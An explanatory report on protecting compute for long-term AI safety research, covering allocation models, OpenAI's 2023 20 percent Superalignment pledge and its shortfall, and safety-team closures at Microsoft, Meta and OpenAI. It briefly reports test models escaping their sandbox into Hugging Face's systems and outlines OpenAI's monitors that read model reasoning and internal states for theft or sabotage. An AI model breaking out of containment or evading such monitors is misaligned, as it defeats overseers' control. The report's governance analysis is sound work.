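# Protecting budgets and compute for long-term safety research inside AI companies

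## What ring-fencing means and why safety research might need it

Ring-fencing means reserving money, staff or equipment for one purpose and barring managers from moving them to another. If a government ring-fences a road grant to a town, for example, the town may spend it only on roads. In the AI industry, the term covers resources that companies set aside, or that outsiders urge them to set aside, for research on keeping AI systems from causing harm. Most of the debate is about compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which companies measure in chip-hours or as a share of their total. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in 2023, promising safety research 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

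### How an AI company divides its compute

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their chips mainly to serve customers, do capability research and do safety research. Serving customers means running finished models that answer questions or write code for pay. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better ways to build them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the division as x + s + i = 1, where x is the share of compute for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Because the shares add up to 1, a company that wants to give safety one more percentage point has to take it from customers or capability research. Gan's starting scenario gives 50 percent to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety.

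*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) breaks the total down further in an invented example. Capability research takes 64 percent, serving customers 19 percent, research with minimal effect on capabilities 4 percent, and automatic filters against misuse another 4 percent. Seven percent is idle because machines are down, kept as spares, or not yet in use. The last 2 percent serves customers and also produces training data.

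A company that runs short of chips can buy or rent more, but rarely immediately. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a roughly 30 percent rise in the price of a chip-hour in the first months of 2026. CoreWeave, a firm that rents out computing power, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025, and still needed some weeks by the end of that year. Every chip can also earn money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the literal key*. A finance department can therefore estimate what a chip in the research division costs in lost sales, but nobody can make a comparable estimate of what safety research will return.

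### Speculative and operational safety

Operational safety is the testing, monitoring and misuse filtering of models that a company is now training or selling. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded its monitoring, a month after models under test had broken out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. The new monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and a run stops if staff cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes. The cost, as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026), is about 20 percent of the inference compute that the monitors cover, inference being the running of a trained model. (The figure has no connection with the pledge of 2023.)

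Speculative safety research deals with the risks of future, more capable systems and has no expected product use. One example is research on how people could supervise a model whose work they can no longer check themselves. Groups such as Anthropic's Alignment team do this kind of work. Anthropic's *Research* page says the team develops ways to keep future models helpful, honest and harmless. *Core Views on AI Safety*, also from Anthropic, admits that the company's whole picture of rapid AI progress may be wrong, but argues that it is plausible enough to justify very serious research and planning.

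Managers inside a company have reason to defend operational safety work. They need the tests and filters to release a model, and a breach like the one at Hugging Face quickly shows them why monitoring is needed. Speculative research is harder to defend because no launch depends on its results. Outside rules may not help it much either. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that proposes ways to slow AI development, concedes that a legal ceiling on risk may give companies too little reason to do long-run safety research.

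Companies often report routine monitoring and long-term research together as "safety", so a rising total can hide a shrinking research programme. OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute the new monitors cover. Monitoring would use 2 percent of the total if they cover a tenth of it, and 10 percent if they cover half. The boundary between the two kinds of work also changes over time, as some routine monitoring began as research with no obvious customer. OpenAI's system, for example, includes classifiers that monitor a model's internal state, a technique that draws on interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

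### The commitment problem

Suppose a company's leaders sincerely value speculative safety research. In January they assign it 1,000 chips for the year. In March a new product draws more users than anyone expected, and the product team asks for 300 of those chips for six weeks. The research has no deadline and its results may be years away, so a six-week delay hardly matters. Customers who can't get in, however, will go to a competitor. The leaders lend the chips. In June a rival releases a better model, and they lend 500 for equally good reasons. By December the researchers have never had all 1,000 chips for long enough to finish a large experiment, even though nobody decided against the research and each loan was defensible.

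Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that looks best in advance stops looking best when someone has to carry it out, even if everyone acts in good faith. A ring-fence, if it works, takes away managers' choice to abandon the plan when they are under deadline pressure.

In the spring of 2025, a new image generator drew so many users that OpenAI borrowed compute from its research division and slowed the release of features, as Okemwa reported in *Sam Altman says "OpenAI was forced to do a lot*. Altman said that OpenAI did not have hundreds of thousands of chips sitting idle. The company's president, Greg Brockman, later said in a video that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to invest in research, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. Both reports concern research in general, and neither shows that a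 safety team lost chips. But speculative safety research has a weaker claim on the chips after a surge than capability research, which at least leads to the next product.

There is a reasonable argument for lending the chips every time, provided the company repays the loan. According to OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, growth "funds continued investment in research, infrastructure, and safety". If a chip that serves a customer today pays for two research chips next year, the researchers end up with more compute. But slower growth would not make repayment easier. Anthropic has cloud commitments worth billions of dollars, which would put heavy pressure on its margins if customer demand slowed, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company therefore has a reason to put off repayment when demand is high, because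 customers need the chips, and also when demand is low, because it needs the money.

### Four devices

A fixed share is a promise to give safety research a stated percentage of a resource. If the percentage applies to the company's current compute, the allocation grows with the company and nobody has to renegotiate it each year. In Gan's scenario, where total compute doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent is twice as much compute after half a year. The total that the percentage applies to is called the base, and even a generous percentage of a small base can be a small amount.

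Researchers who plan a two-year experiment, or who are thinking of leaving a university post for a company, may care less about a percentage than about whether the funds will last. A multi-year guarantee gives them a fixed amount of money or number of staff for a fixed term. AI companies already offer customers contracts of this type. Since May 2026, OpenAI has offered access to compute under commitments of one, two or three years (Chowdhry, 2026, *OpenAI*). But if a guarantee is in dollars, a 30 percent rise in the price of a chip-hour means the same money buys 23 percent fewer chip-hours.

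If safety research has its own line in the company's budget, a manager who wants its money has to make a transfer that others can see. For compute, the equivalent is a quota in the software that assigns jobs to chips. The alternative is a shared pool, which lets the company move capacity at will between research, training and customers. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Even with a separate budget line, the company may halve the amount the next year, and the line's visibility may make it easier to cut.

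Even with a share, a guarantee or a budget line, the executives who face the product deadline may still make the final decision. Under a board-level commitment, the directors adopt the rule and management needs their consent to change it. Anthropic's structure could support such a rule. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust of financially disinterested people who can elect a majority of the board. Those directors would still have to adopt a rule reserving compute for safety research.

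### Five questions to put to any promise

Companies can combine these devices, and their announcements seldom make clear which of them they mean. Five questions bring out most of what matters:

1. What is the base?
2. Over what period does the promise run?
3. For whom, and for what work, does the company reserve the resource?
4. Who can revoke the promise?
5. Who can check that the company keeps it?

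Take an invented company that announces: "We will dedicate 10 percent of our compute to safety research over the next three years."

The base could be all of the company's compute or only the part it uses for research. In a company with Dean and Larsen's example shares, research of every kind takes 68 percent of the total, so a promise of 10 percent of research compute would reserve only 6.8 percent of the total. The base could also be the compute the company has on the day of the announcement, and then the reserved share would shrink as the company's compute grew. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the invented company's compute grew at that pace, the reserved chips would be 10 percent of its total on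 the first day, 2.5 percent after one year and about 0.6 percent after two.

A promise to give safety research 10 percent of compute "over the next three years" could mean 10 percent every month or 10 percent of the three-year total. If compute grows fourfold each year, about three quarters of the chip-hours fall in the third year. Under the second reading, the company could give safety research nothing for two years and 13 percent in the third, and still keep its promise. That delay would do more harm than these figures show if Gan is right that safety knowledge protects a company more when acquired early, because it lowers every later risk.

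In the announcement, the company names no team and does not define safety research. Under the same example shares, it already uses 4 percent of its compute for misuse filters and 4 percent for research that does little for capabilities. If it counts both, it is two percentage points short of its target, and it can close that gap by using more compute for filters, without giving any more to speculative safety research.

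Whoever announced the promise can presumably withdraw it, since the announcement mentions no board vote or contract. Companies do change voluntary pledges. Anthropic had a policy to stop building AI tools if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, according to Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. Anthropic later loosened that pledge, according to the headline of the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

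Nobody outside the invented company could check any of this. To fix this, Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the company divided its compute as reported and look for chips it had left out of the report.

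A tighter version of the promise might read: "In every quarter until the end of 2029, at least 10 percent of all the compute we use will go to research on the risks of systems more capable than today's, excluding the monitoring and filtering of current models. Only a public vote of the board can change this, and an outside auditor will publish the figures." Most executives would be reluctant to sign this version because it settles all five questions.

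### The case against ring-fencing

They would have some good reasons to be reluctant, because needs change, sometimes within weeks. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that it had to monitor far more of its own training and testing, it needed compute quickly. If a tenth of its chips had been reserved for speculative research under a rule it couldn't waive, the company would have had to find the capacity elsewhere, even though the monitoring was also safety work and more urgent.

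Reserved compute may also sit idle. Safety teams can run short of people or worthwhile experiments before they run short of chips, and idle chips are expensive while customers are waiting. The company could lend out the spare capacity and let the researchers recall it, but the commitment problem starts with such loans. If the team must use its quota or lose it, researchers have a reason to run larger experiments than they need. The AI Futures Project suggests starting a legal minimum share at about 5 percent, which is low enough to do little harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it once the arrangement seems to work.

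How much flexibility a company loses is uncertain. In Gan's model, a constant share does little harm even if the regulator commits to it before anyone knows how safety research works. This holds across the rules and assumptions Gan tested, though the numbers come from a scenario and not from any company's records. The one large exception is when safety work also advances capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of the two, and Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for an exact classification. If they are right, such overlap may be normal, and whoever enforces a ring-fence will have to check what researchers do with their chips as well as how many they get.

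## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

### The announcement

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research group, the Superalignment team, and promised it a large amount of compute. The team was to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems.

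OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the pledge twice, and the two versions differ on what the compute was for. Under the headline, OpenAI wrote that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which reads as a promise to the team. The main text adds the words "over the next four years" and dedicates the compute to superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems far smarter than people do what people intend. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so the new team would do only part of the work the compute was reserved for. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan (2023), Leike gave both versions in one sentence, saying the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

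OpenAI was clearer about the type of work the pledge covered. It wrote that the team's research was in addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse, disinformation and bias. The pledge was therefore for speculative safety research rather than operational safety.

The plan also needed a great deal of compute. Because people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them, the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a human at this kind of research, and let it work on the problem of controlling its successors. To train it, the team would use other AI systems to help evaluate its output. To validate it, they would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internals. Finally, they would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether their methods caught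 them. Each of these steps means training or running models, often many of them. Leike told Filan that he wanted to automate 99 percent or more of the tasks in alignment research, and that recruiting AI scales better than recruiting people because "all you need to do is buy more GPUs". (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI companies use.)

On the same page, OpenAI invited machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to apply. A promise of compute gives such researchers a strong reason to join. Leike posted that 20 percent of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

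### What 20 percent could mean

The promise was soon reported in different ways. The Decoder described it as 20 percent of "today's secured computing power", which is close to OpenAI's own wording. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", so its readers could have thought the 20 percent also applied to chips that OpenAI would receive over the next four years. In August, Wiblin, head of research at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told podcast listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, without mentioning a cutoff date.

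These differences matter because OpenAI's compute was growing quickly. Suppose the company used 100 units of compute in the first year after the promise and tripled that amount every year. It would use 4,000 units over the four years. A fixed 20 percent share of each year's compute would give safety research 800 units.

The promise could be read as a yearly grant, which gives the researchers 20 percent of the first year's compute in each of four years, or 80 units in all. This is the natural reading for someone who thinks of compute as a stock of chips. OpenAI would set aside a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023, and the researchers would keep them for four years.

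Someone who thinks of compute as a quantity of chip-hours could read the promise as a one-off grant. OpenAI would then owe 20 units in total and could spread them over the four years, or 5 units a year if divided evenly.

| Year after the promise | Total compute | Fixed share | Yearly grant | One-off grant, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2 | 300 | 60 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
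| 3 | 900 | 180 (20%) | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 540 (20%) | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| All four years | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

The fixed share yields forty times as much compute as the one-off grant. Read literally, "secured to date" in OpenAI's wording rules out the fixed share, although that is what Wiblin's listeners would have understood. The wording leaves unclear whether the grant was yearly or one-off.

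Tripling is a fair assumption. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, which Epoch AI gives as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. On average, capacity slightly more than tripled each year. OpenAI rounded the 2023 figure to a single digit, so the true growth could have been anywhere from 2.7-fold to 3.6-fold a year. The figures also leave out roughly the first six months after the promise. Growth seems to have continued since, as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

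Electrical capacity also understates the growth in compute, since newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. At that rate, a yearly grant would fall to 0.3 percent of the total in the fourth year. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 would have been about 20,000 H100s, or 1.2 percent of its compute two years later.

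### Refused requests

OpenAI never made the pledge a separate line in its budget. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, an article for Fortune, relied on half a dozen unnamed people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They said that the team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter, and that it received far less than 20 percent. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

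Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 percent a year for four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. Under the last schedule, managers could have refused nearly every request until the summer of 2026 without breaking the promise.

A company that cared only about solving the problem might well have given the team a little compute at first and a lot later. The team had about 25 members at the end, so 20,000 H100s would have been 800 chips for each of them. The automated researcher that was supposed to use most of the compute did not exist yet, and a chip bought in 2026 does far more than one bought in 2023. But the team was asking for more compute than it got, so it evidently had uses for more chips. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI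 model controlled a stronger one, but according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble getting compute then grew worse, because the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its allocation. Another source disagreed, saying the team had faced the same trouble from the beginning.

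Both accounts may be accurate, but they suggest different causes. If the team had reasonable access until November, its compute depended on the standing of one executive, who lost it in a dispute about something else. If the team never had reasonable access, OpenAI announced the pledge without arranging to deliver it. Either way, McGrew and Murati could refuse a request without breaking any internal rule.

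### The team's end

Sutskever announced in May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In the same series of posts, he said that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team, ten months into its planned four years, and would move them to other jobs in the company.

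Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing the models under development than on ways to make future, more powerful models safe. OpenAI did not say that it was ending research on superintelligence, and former members of the team may have continued it in other groups. But after May 2024 there was no longer a team that could ask for the 20 percent of compute or complain that it had not arrived. The company later closed other safety teams as well.

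In September 2024, William Saunders, a former employee who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). He gave no figures for those resources.

### One to two percent

The Superalignment team actually had between 1 and 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher on the team added that most of the team's compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The researchers believed that the company was keeping better hardware for work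 that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

According to the same article, Altman had earlier talked of endowing a prize for alignment research, but in the spring of 2023 he stopped mentioning it and argued for a team inside the company instead. An endowment would have been far better protected, since OpenAI's managers could not have taken money back from it at the next quarterly budget meeting. But Leike told the reporters that the pledge to the in-house team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, OpenAI benefited from the promise as soon as it announced it, and the researchers who stayed because of it had no way to enforce it.

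The evidence for a large shortfall is good but not conclusive. Fortune and the New Yorker both relied on unnamed sources, and the six in one article may include some of the four in the other. These people had lost an argument about resources, which gave them a motive to describe it in the worst light. But they also took a risk by talking. Fortune's sources feared for their jobs or their shares, because OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested equity if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back any equity and was changing the paperwork. The two articles, published almost two years apart, agree with each other and are consistent with what Leike and Saunders said in public. A log of chip-hours by team would settle the matter, but only OpenAI could supply one.

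Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company, and the case produced sworn testimony in May 2026, though little of it concerns compute. In a video deposition, Murati said Altman had once falsely told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization", according to the news site NeuronFeed. Both statements support Leike's complaint about priorities, but neither is evidence of how much compute his team had. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. The verdict is not evidence of whether OpenAI kept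 its promise on compute either, because Musk had sued over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company.

If the figure of 1 to 2 percent is right, the team received at most a tenth of what a fixed share or a yearly grant would have given it. It existed only in the first year after the promise, when either would have provided 20 percent. Its compute was closer to what a one-off grant would have provided. The New Yorker's sources gave a percentage of the company's compute, presumably its compute at the time, while the promise was based on the compute of July 2023. If the total was tripling every year, it was about 2.5 times as large by May 2024, and 2 percent of it would have been 5 percent of the July 2023 compute, the yearly rate of an evenly spread one-off grant. The team may therefore have reached that rate in its last weeks if it received 2 percent, but for most of its existence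 it would still have been below it.

The old hardware is a less clear breach of the promise than it sounds. The compute that OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023 was largely the chips it was using then, which were bound to become its oldest. When a pledge is based on the compute a company has secured by a fixed date, the researchers' share of the total therefore shrinks as the company grows, and the company can meet its obligation with chips that its product teams no longer want.

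### OpenAI's later account of the promise

In July 2024 five U.S. senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They wanted to know what steps it was taking if so, and the actual percentage if not.

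When the senators restated the promise, they left out "secured to date", which made it much larger because it now covered 20 percent of all OpenAI's compute instead of 20 percent of a fixed amount. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with the broader term "AI safety", which made the promise easier to keep. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving it.

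Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. Kwon's letter based the 20 percent on the computing resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023. He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to support safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman then described the commitment in a post as allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

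| Statement | Base | Period for the compute | For whom or what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, top of the page | Compute secured by July 2023 | None given | "This effort", next to the news of one new team |
| Announcement, main text | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | Several years | AI safety across the company |
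| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts across the company |

Critics replied that the announcement named one team in the same sentence as the pledge, and that people inside and outside OpenAI had understood for a year that the compute was for that team. The blogger thezvi accuses OpenAI and Altman of breaking a valuable promise and trying to make people forget it.

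The main text of the announcement gives some support to OpenAI's point about the team, because it does not reserve the compute for Superalignment and it mentions other teams. But those teams were to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and the same text treats the safety of current models as separate work. Kwon's phrase "AI safety" covers both, so his version of the promise is broader than either version from 2023, and OpenAI could keep it without doing any speculative research.

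Kwon's account is also hard to reconcile with what the team received. If other groups at OpenAI were using the rest of the 20 percent for superintelligence alignment, then the team, which the company called its "chief basic research bet," had a tenth or less of the promised compute. OpenAI could have answered the critics by naming those groups and saying how much compute each had.

Murati reportedly said the commitment was never realistic, which seems to contradict Kwon's assurance that the company was upholding it, but they may have been talking about different amounts. Murati may have meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, every year, for one team of 25, which would have been a severe burden on a company short of chips. If Kwon meant a fifth of its July 2023 compute, spread over several years and all work that counts as safety, the commitment would hardly have been noticeable by 2026.

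### The monitoring overhead of August 2026

Another 20 percent figure appeared in August 2026, for the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the compute used for this monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", so the figure is not a share of all OpenAI's compute or of the compute it had in 2023.

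OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever models at or above the level of its Sol model use tools, such as a web browser, during evaluation or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). It also requires the monitoring for any tool use by Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI thought might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. The classifiers that monitor a model's internal state run at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI notes that the cost varies widely between workloads. It will not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web.

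This is operational safety, since the monitors look for data theft, unauthorised access and sabotage by models that OpenAI is training or running now. In the same post, OpenAI describes alignment research under a separate heading and says it is investing "aggressively" in that research, but gives no figure.

OpenAI's 2023 announcement reserved the compute for finding out whether safety methods would still work on a model much smarter than its supervisors. Using those methods to monitor current models is a different task. Someone could still count the monitoring as part of the 2023 programme, because it uses AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and looks for signs of trouble inside a model, as the Superalignment team wanted to do.

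The distinction has large consequences in the example with 100 units. In the fourth year after the promise, from July 2026 to July 2027, OpenAI would use 2,700 units. The monitoring uses a fifth as much compute as it covers, so monitoring 100 units would take 20. If OpenAI counted this as "safety efforts across the entire company", it could deliver an entire one-off grant in that year by monitoring less than 4 percent of its compute. To deliver all 80 units of a yearly grant, it would have to monitor about 15 percent. Only a fixed share would be impractical to deliver this way, because using 540 units that year would require monitoring every chip in the company.

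OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for the sake of monitoring, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured computing environments before other work. But OpenAI was reacting to a breach, and the Superalignment team could cite no breach when it asked for chips in 2023 and 2024.

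### The five questions

OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured as of July 2023, but it never said how much compute that was or what "secured" meant. OpenAI rents most of its compute from cloud companies, so it could have been counting only the chips in use at the time or everything it had under contract, including capacity that was not yet running. The total under contract might have been several times larger.

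OpenAI promised the compute over four years, ending in July 2027, but set no schedule. It can therefore still say that the time has not run out. In the example with 100 units, it could deliver an entire one-off grant in the first half of 2027 with about 1.5 percent of its compute in those months.

The top of the announcement suggests that the compute would go to the Superalignment team, but the main text suggests that it could go to any team working on superintelligence alignment. The promise was clearest about the compute's purpose, which was to solve superintelligence alignment. Kwon and Altman widened that purpose a year later.

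OpenAI did not say who could revoke the promise, and mentioned no board vote or contract. In practice nobody had to revoke it, because managers turned down one request for compute after another and the company closed the team. OpenAI's chief strategy officer then wrote that the commitment still stood.

The announcement also gave no way to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Even the team's members, who knew roughly how much compute they had, could not calculate how much they had been promised. The public learned of the shortfall from resignation posts and from people who risked losing their shares by talking to reporters. Five senators asked the company directly and received an assurance. If OpenAI had stated the pledge in July 2023 as a number of chip-hours per quarter, the team could have checked by October whether it had received that amount.

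## Safety units closed at Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

OpenAI's Superalignment team was one of several safety groups that AI companies closed between 2023 and 2026. Microsoft and Meta each closed a responsible AI team in 2023. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work.) The companies defended each closure in much the same way, by saying that other groups would carry on the work.

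The Microsoft and Meta teams mostly worked on problems in current products, such as bias, privacy and the copying of artists' styles. Their closures are evidence of how separate units fare when a company is in a hurry. Neither team did much speculative research, so the closures are not evidence of how that kind of work fares.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

The ethics and society team helped Microsoft's product designers apply the company's AI principles. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the principles, but designers often couldn't tell what they meant for a particular product. The ethics and society team explained this to them and created rules where none existed. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined the harm a product might do while they could still change it. The team belonged to the Cognition group, which researches and builds AI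 services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*.

The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft cut it to about seven and transferred most of the members to other parts of the company. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of a meeting where John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the cut. He said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused because the pressure had not changed. But he promised that the team was not going away, only "evolving", with more of its work happening inside the product teams.

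That promise lasted about five months. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft told the remaining members on a video call that it was eliminating the team as part of 10,000 layoffs.

Microsoft is very unlikely to have closed the team to save money. Its seven people were less than 0.1 percent of the layoffs, and the larger cut in October had mostly consisted of transfers within the company. Microsoft had by then invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Montgomery wanted the staff closer to the products that were supposed to earn this money. Ring-fencing the team's staff would have barred the October transfers.

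Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its principles. It also thanked the team for its "trailblazing work" (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft that still worked on responsible AI after the closure. The company kept people who wrote rules and people who built products, but current and former employees said that it no longer had a team dedicated to connecting the two.

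In 2022, in one of its last projects, the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. In tests, a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for the work of artists whose names users searched for. Employees say that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft says that it changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo led to more work by its responsible AI staff. If the employees are right, the product group could already overrule the team before it closed, so closing it may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

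### Meta's Responsible AI team

In October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which worked on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency. Meta broke up the team about a month later.

Meta laid off some members of its responsible AI team earlier in the year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and reassigned the rest in November. Most went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to develop products, and the others went to AI infrastructure. Meta did not disclose how many people it moved. The news site Verdict described the change as part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI.

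An earlier reorganisation had moved the team from Meta's central AI division to Social Impact, a group that makes tools for nonprofits, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had said the central division made it hard to turn machine learning into marketable applications. If the team still reported to Social Impact in November 2023, it was far from the language models Meta was racing to release, and that month's move would have brought most of its members closer to the systems that most needed their attention.

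Meta's spokesman, Jon Carvill, said that the members would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. His statement is too general to check, but some of the work probably continued. In its statement for the summit, Meta described how employees, contractors and outside firms had tried to provoke its language model Llama 2 into harmful answers before release. It had also submitted the model to a public hacking event with over 2,500 participants. Meta needs such tests for every new model, so it had a reason to continue them even without a Responsible AI team.

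In May 2025 Meta again split a large AI organisation into smaller teams, hoping to speed up product development (Axios, *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*, 2025). This would have made the team's projects harder to trace further.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024 without announcing a cut. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, said in August that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) lists eight departures besides Sutskever and Leike: John Schulman, a cofounder, and the researchers Bills, Burda, Burns, Kirchner, Markov, Uesato and Wu.

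Kokotajlo told Goldman he did not think they had coordinated, and that people were "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He couldn't speak for all of them, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in deciding what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not dispute the numbers and replied that it was proud of its safety record.

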